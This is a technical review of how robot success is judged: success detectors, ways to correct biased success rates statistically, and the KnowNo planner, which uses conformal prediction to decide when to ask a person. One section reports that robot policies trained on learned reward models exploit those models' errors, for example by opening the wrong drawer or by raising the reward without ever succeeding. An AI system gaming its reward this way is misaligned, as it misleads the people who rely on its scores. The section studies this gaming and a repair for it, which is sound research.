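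A second camera view can help when the system asks about it separately. Guan and colleagues used judges to select attempts for training a simple robot controller. In their worst case, the trained controller succeeded 75.6% of the time. This rose to 94.0% when the system queried a second view after each "success" verdict and kept only attempts that passed both. In the grapes example, Gemma had every view it needed in a single prompt, which suggests why asking separately may matter. Using a stricter cut-off instead is less reliable. In another setting, it discarded about two thirds of the true successes in a diagnostic set, and the controller's success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

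### Touch and force

FailBench gives detectors only images and text, although four of its collections also include force or sound recordings, and *REASSEMBLE* includes both. Nobody has yet reported whether these recordings would raise a detector's score on the assembly attempts, where detectors do worst.

There is good evidence that touch and force sensing help robots act. *TacO* (2026) found that policies with only vision tended to put a plug in the wrong place, push lightly and let go, much as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the charger. Policies with touch sensors inserted it more often. In *ContactDP* (2026), force readings raised a trained policy's success at inserting connectors from 40.0–70.4% to 87.4–93.2%, depending on the connector, and touch raised it to at least 95.8%. In *TacZero* (2026), a general-purpose model with no such training inserted a peg in 15 of 20 trials with touch readings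 and 10 of 20 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how a model uses such readings. GPT-6 Astra received camera images, force and touch readings, and written guidance on interpreting them, and fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors on a physical robot. In simulation, the researchers hid the force readings from the model but let the arm's controller keep using them. Successes on four tasks fell from 38 to 33 of 40, but insertions fell only from 8 to 7 of 10. However, seven of the eight insertions with the readings happened while the model was still aligning the peg, whereas all seven without them came from a forced final push that the instructions prescribed.

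None of this measures how well a model judges a finished attempt. *CoTacWAM* (2026) comes closer, with a policy that uses vision and touch and tries again after confirming that it has failed. Retries raised its success rate at insertion from 50% to 80%. That gain depends on corrective movements as well as on noticing the failure, so it doesn't measure the policy's judgment alone.

A more direct test used the robot's own record of its arm's movements and how far its gripper was open. This record can reveal a gripper that closed on nothing, but it does not measure force. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) gave the raw numbers to Gemini 3.1 Pro along with the video. The model's failure-detection score rose from 95.8% to 98.2% on short recordings, but only from 67% to 68% on recordings that averaged 54 seconds. The score of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on the long recordings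 fell from 88% to 83%. Dong and colleagues' own system turned the numbers into plain descriptions, such as the gripper opening, and used them to choose which frames to examine. It scored 99.3% on the short recordings and 87% on the long ones. Force readings might need similar treatment before a detector could use them.

### Near misses, newer models and better robots

FailBench leaves out many of the attempts that people would find hard to judge. Navasardyan and colleagues dropped the categories for partial progress, "suboptimal" results and near-completion from the collections that had them, so a detector in everyday use may face harder cases. One collection also marks an attempt as a failure if anything abnormal happened at any point, so a detector that correctly reported the final result could be marked wrong if the robot had recovered from a slip.

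All the robots in FailBench are tabletop arms with two-finger grippers, so it doesn't cover humanoids, mobile robots or robot hands. Only 98 attempts involve two arms.

The panel also has no GPT-6 or Claude model. GPT-6 Astra has scored above 0.77 on other recordings, in two SO-101 tasks and as the fresh judge in RUIBench. It would probably beat Gemini 3 Flash on FailBench too, but those tests used different tasks and cameras, so they don't show by how much or whether the problem with contact would remain.

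A detector's score can also go out of date when the robot improves. Guan and colleagues trained their controller on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, which raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. They used the same judge, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after. Attempts that ended with the cube still in the air fell from 15.9% to 1.8%, but the judge accepted 50.0% of these, up from 31.1%, because the cube was more often below the rim of the tray. Undetected failures of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, so the robot was safer to rely on. This result comes from one judge and one camera position in simulation, and the training method explains part of the rise in acceptance. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, including failures, had already raised the judge's acceptance rate for these failures to 41.4%.

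## Using success detectors to grade robots, and correcting their errors

The best detector on FailBench got one verdict in four wrong, which makes it unreliable for judging any single attempt. But researchers who test a robot usually want its success rate over many attempts, and they can correct the detector's estimate of that rate if they know enough about its errors. People make fewer errors, but they take a long time to run and grade enough attempts.

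### What human grading costs

Researchers typically compare motion policies on only 20 to 30 real attempts, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. If a robot succeeds in 15 of 25 attempts, its observed success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. If a second robot succeeds in 20 of 25, the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 45 percentage points, so the two could be equally good. Estimating a rate near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 attempts.

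Tests of that size take a lot of labor. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) notes that a full comparison of OpenVLA, an open motion policy, with its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work.

One way to manage the work is to share it. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at seven institutions compare seven policies on the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, the evaluator chose a task and a scene, and a central server picked two policies at random. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were, then scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better. A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets

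$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Atreya and colleagues extended this model to account for task difficulty, because a task that every policy fails gives little evidence about which policy is better.

RoboArena's evaluators collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total, and the researchers ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its ranking and the reference come from the same tasks and evaluators.

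Preferences also give only a ranking, not a success rate. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that it is hard to isolate the effect of a single factor because evaluators choose their own tasks.

### AutoEval's robot stations

AutoEval instead automates most of the process. Zhou and colleagues built three stations, each with a small robot arm and a fixed camera. The tasks were opening and closing a drawer, moving a plastic eggplant into a sink or a basket, and folding a cloth. After each attempt, a success detector judges an image of the result, and a second learned policy puts the objects back. If this reset keeps failing, the system messages a person.

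To make a detector for one station, the researchers steered the arm by hand for less than ten minutes, saved about 1,000 images and labelled them. They then fine-tuned PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They used a detector only when its accuracy was above 95%, and otherwise retrained it with the images it had got wrong. The detector's task is much easier than FailBench's, because the detector sees only one scene from one camera under constant lighting.

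A new station takes one to three hours of human work to set up. In one 24-hour run, a station completed about 850 attempts and needed a person three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took about three minutes of human time, compared with around 16 hours for the same number of attempts by hand.

They checked AutoEval against human evaluation on six policies, with 50 attempts per policy at each task. The success counts had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The published counts also allow a comparison by task:

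| Task | Successes by AutoEval (of 300) | Successes by human evaluation (of 300) | Correlation across the six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 104 | 98 | 0.99 |
| Close the drawer | 165 | 153 | 1.00 |
| Eggplant to basket | 46 | 46 | 1.00 |
| Eggplant to sink | 47 | 47 | 1.00 |
| Fold the cloth | 46 | 35 | 0.72 |

On the cloth task, AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 trials for one policy, Open π0, while human evaluation counted 3. The higher count moved the policy from fourth place to second. Across all tasks, the two counts differed for 12 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, and AutoEval's was higher in ten of them. AutoEval therefore seems to misclassify failures as successes more often than the reverse, as many detectors do.

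### What the comparison leaves unmeasured

A high correlation does not rule out such a bias. If AutoEval added ten points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. High correlations are also easy to get when policies differ greatly, as on the sink task, where one policy succeeded 47 times and the other five never did.

Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the comparison tests the whole system rather than the detector alone. The published totals don't match up individual attempts, so an accepted failure can cancel out a rejected success. The 95% requirement does apply to the detector alone, but Zhou and colleagues checked it on about 100 held-out images and on runs where a person steered the arm, not on the policies' own attempts. The requirement also doesn't separate errors on successes from errors on failures.

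The detector can misgrade an attempt even when it reads the image correctly. In an analysis of 50 attempts to put the eggplant in the sink, Zhou and colleagues found three false successes, all after failed resets. If the eggplant was still in the sink from the previous attempt, the final image would look like a success whatever the robot had done. Du and colleagues require the first clip to show an unfinished task, which would catch this error.

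More attempts reduce the effect of luck but not the detector's bias. With 850 attempts, the 95% interval around a measured success rate of 60% is only about 3 points either way, but a biased detector would shift the whole interval away from the true rate.

### Inverting known error rates

If the detector's error rates are known, a little algebra recovers the true success rate. The share of successes that a detector recognises is its sensitivity, and the share of failures that it recognises is its specificity. For a robot with true success rate *p*, the reported rate *q* combines correctly accepted successes with wrongly accepted failures:

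$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Take the invented judge from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.64. It reported a success rate of 46.8% for the poor robot, which corrects to

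$$\frac{0.468 + 0.64 - 1}{0.90 + 0.64 - 1} = \frac{0.108}{0.54} = 0.20$$

This is the robot's true rate. For the good robot, the reported 73.8% corrects to 70%.

The denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it approaches zero as the detector's accuracy approaches chance, and dividing by it magnifies every error. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. RoboFAC-7B, which labels almost every attempt a failure, is an extreme case. Its denominator on one FailBench collection is 0.067, so the correction would turn a reported rate of 3% into 45%, and 8% into an impossible 120%.

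Uncertainty about the error rates also makes the corrected rate uncertain. If the specificity of 0.64 came from 50 labelled failures, its 95% interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.76. The poor robot's corrected rate would be below zero at the lower limit and 34% at the upper limit.

The most serious problem is that the judge's error rates change from one robot to another. Suppose the judge recognises only 50% of failures on a new robot that also succeeds 20% of the time. It would report a success rate of 58%, which the formula with the old specificity would correct to only 41%. The error rates can also change when the same robot is trained further. As the robot improved in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the judge accepted a larger share of one kind of failure, so a correction based on the old rate would have made the improvement look larger than it was.

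### Prediction-powered inference

In a second correction, a person labels a random sample of the attempts, and the researcher uses that sample to measure how far off the detector's average is. This doesn't require the detector's error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this kind of correction gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

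Write $f_i$ for the detector's verdict on attempt *i* and $Y_i$ for the human label, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the detector judges all *N* attempts and a person labels *n* of them, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The second term is called the rectifier. Suppose the poor robot makes 1,000 attempts and the detector accepts 468 of them. A person labels 100 of the attempts, chosen at random, and finds 20 successes, of which the detector missed 2, and 80 failures, of which it accepted 29. Each missed success adds 1 to the sum, each accepted failure subtracts 1, and the rest add nothing. The rectifier is therefore (2 − 29)/100, or −27 percentage points, and the corrected success rate is 46.8 − 27 = 19.8%.

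The corrected rate is close to the truth, but the detector has not helped. The 95% interval around the corrected rate is about 9.4 points either way, while the 100 human labels alone would give 20% with an interval of about 7.8 points either way. The detector is wrong so often that the differences between its grades and the human labels vary more than the labels do. A detector that was right on 95% of successes and 95% of failures would shrink the interval from about 9.6 to 5.1 points either way for a robot that succeeds 60% of the time. Getting an interval that narrow from human labels alone would take about 350 of them.

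*PPI++* (2023) describes a remedy for poor predictors, a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the detector counts:

$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} f_i\right)$$

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, while a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. For the poor robot, the best weight is about 0.35, and the interval becomes about 7.1 points, slightly narrower than with the labels alone.

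The method fails if the labelled sample is not representative, for example if the person skips recordings that are hard to judge. The person's labels must also be correct. If an image does not show whether a plug is fully seated, the person may make the same mistake as the detector, and the rectifier will not correct it. Each new policy also requires a new labelled sample.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person can check 50 recorded attempts from an AutoEval station in one to two minutes, so a full day's 850 attempts would take about 17 to 34 minutes. AutoEval saves people time mostly by running and resetting the robot without them, not by grading the attempts. A correction based on a sample makes more sense when there are many thousands of recordings, or when a person has to inspect each result physically.

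### Simulated attempts as the cheap predictor

A detector saves grading time, but the robot still has to make every attempt. Badithela and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of physical attempts. Their method replaces the detector's grades with simulated results and takes the true outcomes from a smaller set of physical trials. They ran the same policy on the same objects in simulation and on the physical robot, then used the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results.

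Such a correction is necessary because simulators can be badly wrong about particular policies. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Open π0 put an eggplant in the sink in 47 of 50 physical attempts but only 6 of 50 simulated ones.

Badithela and colleagues first tested a policy that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. They scored attempts from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. On 60 objects, the physical and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated results narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 wide. Reaching that width took over 25% fewer physical trials than it would have without simulation. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was more than 20%.

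When they limited the second policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. Even with a good simulator, adding simulations helps only up to a point. For the second policy, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of physical trials.

### When the verdict is the reward

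Reinforcement learning trains a policy to make the kinds of attempt that earn a high reward more often. If a success detector supplies the reward, training also favours failures that the detector mistakes for successes. Correcting the average score afterwards cannot undo this, because the policy has already learned from the individual scores.

A detector with errors can still be useful for training. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a physical arm on two tasks with rewards from three sources, and tested each resulting policy in 20 attempts:

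| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each result comes from 20 attempts, so 80% and 90% differ by only two successes. The gap between human rewards and Gemini's is much clearer, especially on the first task. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the policies trained with it.

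But accuracy on held-out recordings can miss a failure that becomes common only during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The original policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task but opened the upper drawer further. The table shows how these rates changed after training with different rewards, in percentage points, and how the average score from the reward model Robometer changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

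| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer | Robometer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +0.057 |
| True result from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

Policies trained on Robometer's rewards succeeded slightly less often than those trained on the true result, and chose the wrong drawer much more often. Judged by success rate alone, training with Robometer would seem to have gone well. Using Robometer to grade the finished policies would be even more misleading, because its score rose more than twice as much for the policies trained on its own rewards as for those trained on the true result.

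The problem also appeared on a physical arm, with 120 attempts per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the true result.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.850 for ranking successes above failures. It was weak at detecting wrong objects, with an AUROC of only 0.539 for wrong-drawer attempts, but these attempts made up only about one in six failures and so hardly affected the overall figure. Most of the other failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise.

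The mathematics of training explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together. When training limits how far a policy can move from its starting point, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each attempt *x* by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original. Suppose that 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer, and the other 69% achieve nothing, with invented rewards of 0.70, 0.65, and 0.20 respectively. With $\beta$ at 0.5, successes rise to about 31% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%, while the rest fall to 46%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common because the detector scores them only slightly below successes and well above attempts that achieve nothing.

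This suggests checking, before training, whether any kind of failure already scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues tried this check in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They also found a repair, which was to redraw the recordings with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, so that opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on Robometer's scores for the redrawn recordings raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On the physical arm, the policies trained this way chose the wrong drawer only 10.8% of the time, but they were trained in simulation, where redrawing a scene is easy.

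Training can fail completely when the policy has few real successes to build on. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which the reward from a VLM kept rising during training although the policy never succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These policies, which began with random movements, learned to exploit the models' errors in perception. Policies trained from the same starting point with the paper's own reward model, which was trained partly on recordings of flawed attempts, succeeded on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for each of the other reward models.

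## KnowNo: a planner that asks when it cannot narrow its options to one

A success detector judges an attempt after the robot has made it, but a robot can avoid some failures by asking a person what to do before it moves. Robots that ask questions are older than language-model planners. Ackerman's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* reported on one from Stefanie Tellex's laboratory at Brown University that asked when it was unsure what a person wanted.

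Deciding when to ask is the hard part. A robot that asks about everything saves nobody any work, and one that asks only when its language model reports low confidence relies on the model's own estimate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a planner called KnowNo, which lets the user choose a success rate and then uses a set of labelled examples to determine how unsure it can be before it has to ask. It does this with conformal prediction. As far as Ren and colleagues knew, this was the first use of that technique for planning in language, and later methods build on it.

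### Five options for one instruction

The KnowNo paper's main example is a kitchen robot that a person has told to "place the bowl in the microwave". There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person hasn't specified which one to use, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

The planner is a language model. Its prompt lists the objects in view, gives the instruction and includes a few examples of possible steps in other situations. The model writes four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model again to choose the correct option by answering with a single letter. KnowNo reads the probability the model gives each letter, much as RoboJev reads the scores for "true" and "false".

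KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulator, using instructions such as "put a few blocks in the green bowl", for which the written options varied most in length. With the same success target, the robot asked for help in 79% of trials when KnowNo used letters and in every trial when it used the probabilities of whole sentences.

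KnowNo keeps each option whose probability reaches a threshold, and these options form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks the person to choose, for example, which bowl to use. If the right answer is "an option not listed here" and KnowNo has kept that option, the person can say what to do instead. If KnowNo has dropped the right answer, the person stops the robot, and the attempt counts as a failure.

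### How labelled examples set the threshold

A fixed threshold such as 0.9 would mean little by itself, because a language model can give a high probability to the wrong bowl. Conformal prediction instead derives the threshold from *N* situations in which somebody has already marked the right option. These are the calibration cases. (Here, "calibration" means setting the threshold. It does not make the model's confidence match how often it is right.)

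Write $f(x)_y$ for the probability that the model gives to option *y* in situation *x*. Each calibration case gets a score based on the probability of its right option, $y_i$:

$$s_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

The score is high when the model gave the right option a low probability. The user chooses an error rate $\varepsilon$, for example 0.15 for a success target of 85%. KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the value $\hat{q}$ at the quantile

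$$\frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil}{N}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, $\hat{q}$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ in the sorted list. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps the options

$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(x)_y \geq 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

and the method guarantees that

$$P(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

The proof ranks the new case's score among the *N* calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. KnowNo keeps the right option if the new score is no higher than $\hat{q}$, which is true if the score is in one of the first $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ positions. The probability of that is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

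This argument holds even if the language model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even random scores would give the promised coverage, but the prediction sets would be useless. A poor model gives many correct options a low probability during calibration. This lowers the threshold, so KnowNo keeps more options and the robot asks more often.

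### An example with 19 calibration cases

Suppose that 19 calibration cases produce these scores, in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.91

The robot now gets the instruction about the bowl. Its model gives a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.33 to the metal one, and the other three options share the remaining 0.12. The result depends on the error rate that the user has chosen:

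| Error rate | Position in the list | $\hat{q}$ | Lowest probability kept | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 × 0.90 = 18th | 0.72 | 0.28 | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Asks |
| 25% | 20 × 0.75 = 15th | 0.52 | 0.48 | Plastic bowl | Acts |

The model is equally unsure in both rows, and only the user's tolerance for error differs. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example that a user would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one that tidies a living room.

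The 25% error rate describes how often the method drops the right option across many situations, some clear and some ambiguous, so it does not mean that the plastic bowl has a 75% chance of being right.

A small set of examples also limits how low an error rate the user can set. With 19 examples, the lowest usable rate is 5%. A rate of 1% would require the 20th of the 19 scores, which does not exist, so KnowNo would have to keep all five options and ask every time.

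### A stricter guarantee for one calibration set

The guarantee so far holds only on average over all the calibration sets the user might have collected. A real robot would normally get one set and keep using the threshold from it, and that set might contain too many easy cases. With 19 cases and a target error rate of 10%, about one set in twelve would give a threshold with a true coverage below 80%.

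Vladimir Vovk worked out how much the coverage varies from one set to another in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the error rate used to set the threshold, the true coverage follows a known distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(N+1-v,\ v), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\,\hat{\varepsilon} \rfloor$$

where the brackets now mean rounding down. KnowNo uses this distribution to choose an $\hat{\varepsilon}$ lower than the user's error rate, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would give at least the coverage the user wanted.

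Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases. For a success target of 85%, the largest *v* that gives this assurance is 44, so $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is 44/401, or about 11%. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold as if the user had asked for 89%. The extra four percentage points protect against an unlucky calibration set but also make the robot ask more often.

More examples would shrink this margin. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% at an error rate of 10%. But labeling takes time. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 examples when each task had one step, and about four hours when each had several.

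### Tasks with several steps

A robot that sorts three objects has to choose three times. If KnowNo had an independent 90% chance of keeping the right option at each step, it would keep the right option at all three steps only 73% of the time. Each action also changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent.

Ren and colleagues solved both problems by treating the whole task as one case. They represent a sequence of steps by the lowest probability that the model gives to a right option anywhere in it:

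$$f(\bar{x})_{\bar{y}} = \min_t f(x^t)_{y^t}$$

Suppose that the right options at three steps have probabilities of 0.92, 0.41 and 0.88. KnowNo uses the lowest, 0.41, for the whole sequence and subtracts it from 1 to get a score of 0.59. It derives a probability threshold from such scores in the usual way and applies it at every step. The lowest probability reaches the threshold exactly when all three do, so a guarantee for the sequence ensures that the robot keeps the right option at every step in the promised share of sequences. The robot does not need the later steps in advance.

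The calibration sequences contain only right actions, while a real robot can make a mistake and end up somewhere unfamiliar. The proof still holds because, as long as KnowNo keeps the right option, the robot takes the right step, with or without help, and the task continues to resemble the calibration sequences. If KnowNo drops the right option, the task already counts as a failure, so later steps don't affect the proof.

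A drawback of this solution is that the robot may also ask about easy steps. A single difficult step can determine a sequence's score, and enough sequences like this lower the threshold for every step.

Some instructions have more than one right answer. If somebody asks for a cola, for example, either a Coke or a Pepsi will do. In such cases, KnowNo uses the acceptable option that the model gives the highest probability. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires the person to choose this option, so Ren and colleagues listed the options from most to least probable and asked people to pick the first one that was right.

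### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues mostly used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. They mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which starts with the most probable option and adds others until their total probability exceeds a chosen level. Simple Set has no guarantee because it uses no labelled examples.

In the simulator, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl"). Each method had a success target of 85% and 200 trials with each kind of instruction. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of trials with vague names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

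The researchers also tried asking the language model directly for a list of possible answers, and asking it whether it was certain. Neither method let the user set the success rate. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues had used the second method to decide when a robot should ask for help.

Two experiments used physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to what a person liked. The prompt revealed only some of the preferences, so the planner might know that the person liked corn but not whether they liked avocado. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out. The table separates trials with a right plan from those in which the robot also completed the task:

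| Experiment and method | Success target | Right plan | Task completed | Average number of options kept | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | None | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | None | 41% | 38% | | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
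| Kitchen, Simple Set | None | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | | 0% |

Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set so that both methods would plan equally well, which makes their help rates comparable. KnowNo's help rate was 14 percentage points lower in both tasks, measured per step in sorting and per trial in the kitchen. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. Much of this asking was unavoidable, because the robot had no other way to learn whether the person liked avocado. The sorting results come from 50 trials, so the 76% is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

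Simple Set is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Suppose the kitchen robot had asked an open question in a random 67% of trials and always got the right answer. In the other trials, it would have taken its first choice, which was right 62% of the time. Its plan would then have been right in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62, or about 87% of trials, the same as with KnowNo. In the sorting task, asking at a random 58% of steps would have given about 71%, compared with KnowNo's 76%, assuming three independent steps per trial.

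This comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo, because the person could choose only from the options it had kept. Letting the person name the right step whenever it was missing would have raised KnowNo's success rate without requiring more questions. But the published averages for the kitchen do not show that KnowNo was better than chance at choosing when to ask.

### Weaker models and fewer questions

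Ren and colleagues also tested the kitchen planner on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without the physical robot. The model favoured options D and E whatever they contained. KnowNo still reached a plan success rate of 87%, but it asked for help in 86% of trials instead of 67%.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) give a more extreme example in *CoFineLLM*. They applied the same procedure to Gemma3-1B, a small model that was often confident and wrong, in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. With a success target of 95%, the planner kept all six actions at every step, so it had 100% coverage but also asked for help at every step.

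Wang and colleagues then trained the model to choose the right actions, which reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps. They reduced it further, to 9.7%, by adding a training penalty for wrong actions that reached the threshold alongside the right one. The share of missions the planner completed without asking questions rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Coverage was 98.7% with either kind of training.

Changing how the method builds its sets can also reduce questions. KnowNo's sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's probabilities are accurate, but a small average does not ensure few questions. For example, four sets with 2, 2, 2 and 1 options lead to three questions, while sets with 1, 1, 1 and 5 options lead to only one, even though their average size is larger (2 instead of 1.75). *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that aims to produce more sets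 with a single option while keeping the average size small. On general classification problems, it often reduced the share of sets with more than one option by about 20%, while the average size rose only slightly.

### From a kept option to a completed task

Conformal prediction guarantees only that the right option will be in the set. Ren and colleagues state their result as a guarantee about the task completion rate, which requires a longer argument. For a target of 85%, it goes like this:

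1. New situations come from the same source as the calibration cases, so KnowNo keeps the right option at least 85% of the time.
2. When the robot asks, the person chooses the right option.
3. The text that the planner receives describes the scene correctly.
4. The robot's movements achieve what the chosen step describes.
5. Therefore, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks.

If the last three premises hold only some of the time, their failure rates add to the error rate:

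$$P(\text{task fails}) \leq \varepsilon + P(\text{wrong answer}) + P(\text{wrong description}) + P(\text{failed movement})$$

The user chooses $\varepsilon$, but KnowNo neither measures nor limits the other three terms.

### New situations that resemble the old ones

Ren and colleagues drew their test cases from the same lists and templates as the calibration cases, so their experiments show that the method works when the first premise is true. In a home, that premise could stop being true when a guest gives vaguer instructions or the owner buys a second set of bowls. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that a reliability estimate applies only to inputs like those tested.

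Coverage can stay high when conditions change. Wang and colleagues set their threshold in the original grid world, then tested the planner on 80 missions in another one, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars instead of keys, balls and boxes. Coverage was 98.1%, above the 95% target. The method did not guarantee this result, and the new world was smaller, which may have made the missions easier.

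The guarantee is also an average over situations, so errors can be concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe sets that always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, which still gives 90% coverage. In the kitchen experiment, instructions came in seven equally common types, one of which involved possibly unsafe actions, such as putting a bowl in the microwave. A planner that failed on every instruction of that type and on no others would succeed 86% of the time, meeting the 85% target. The guarantee would not have prevented this, though there is no sign that KnowNo's errors were distributed this way.

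One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of instruction, which would leave about 57 of the 400 cases for each. To remain 99% sure of meeting an 85% target, KnowNo would have to set each threshold at an error rate of about 5% instead of 11%, so it would generally ask for help more often. The robot would also have to recognise an unsafe instruction before choosing the threshold for it.

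KnowNo also ignores how much harm a mistake could do. It uses the same threshold for choosing between two drawers as for choosing between two bowls, one of which could start a fire. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* relates KnowNo to an older approach in which a system hands a decision to a person when the expected improvement outweighs the burden and delay of asking. KnowNo's rule considers neither the expected improvement nor the burden and delay.

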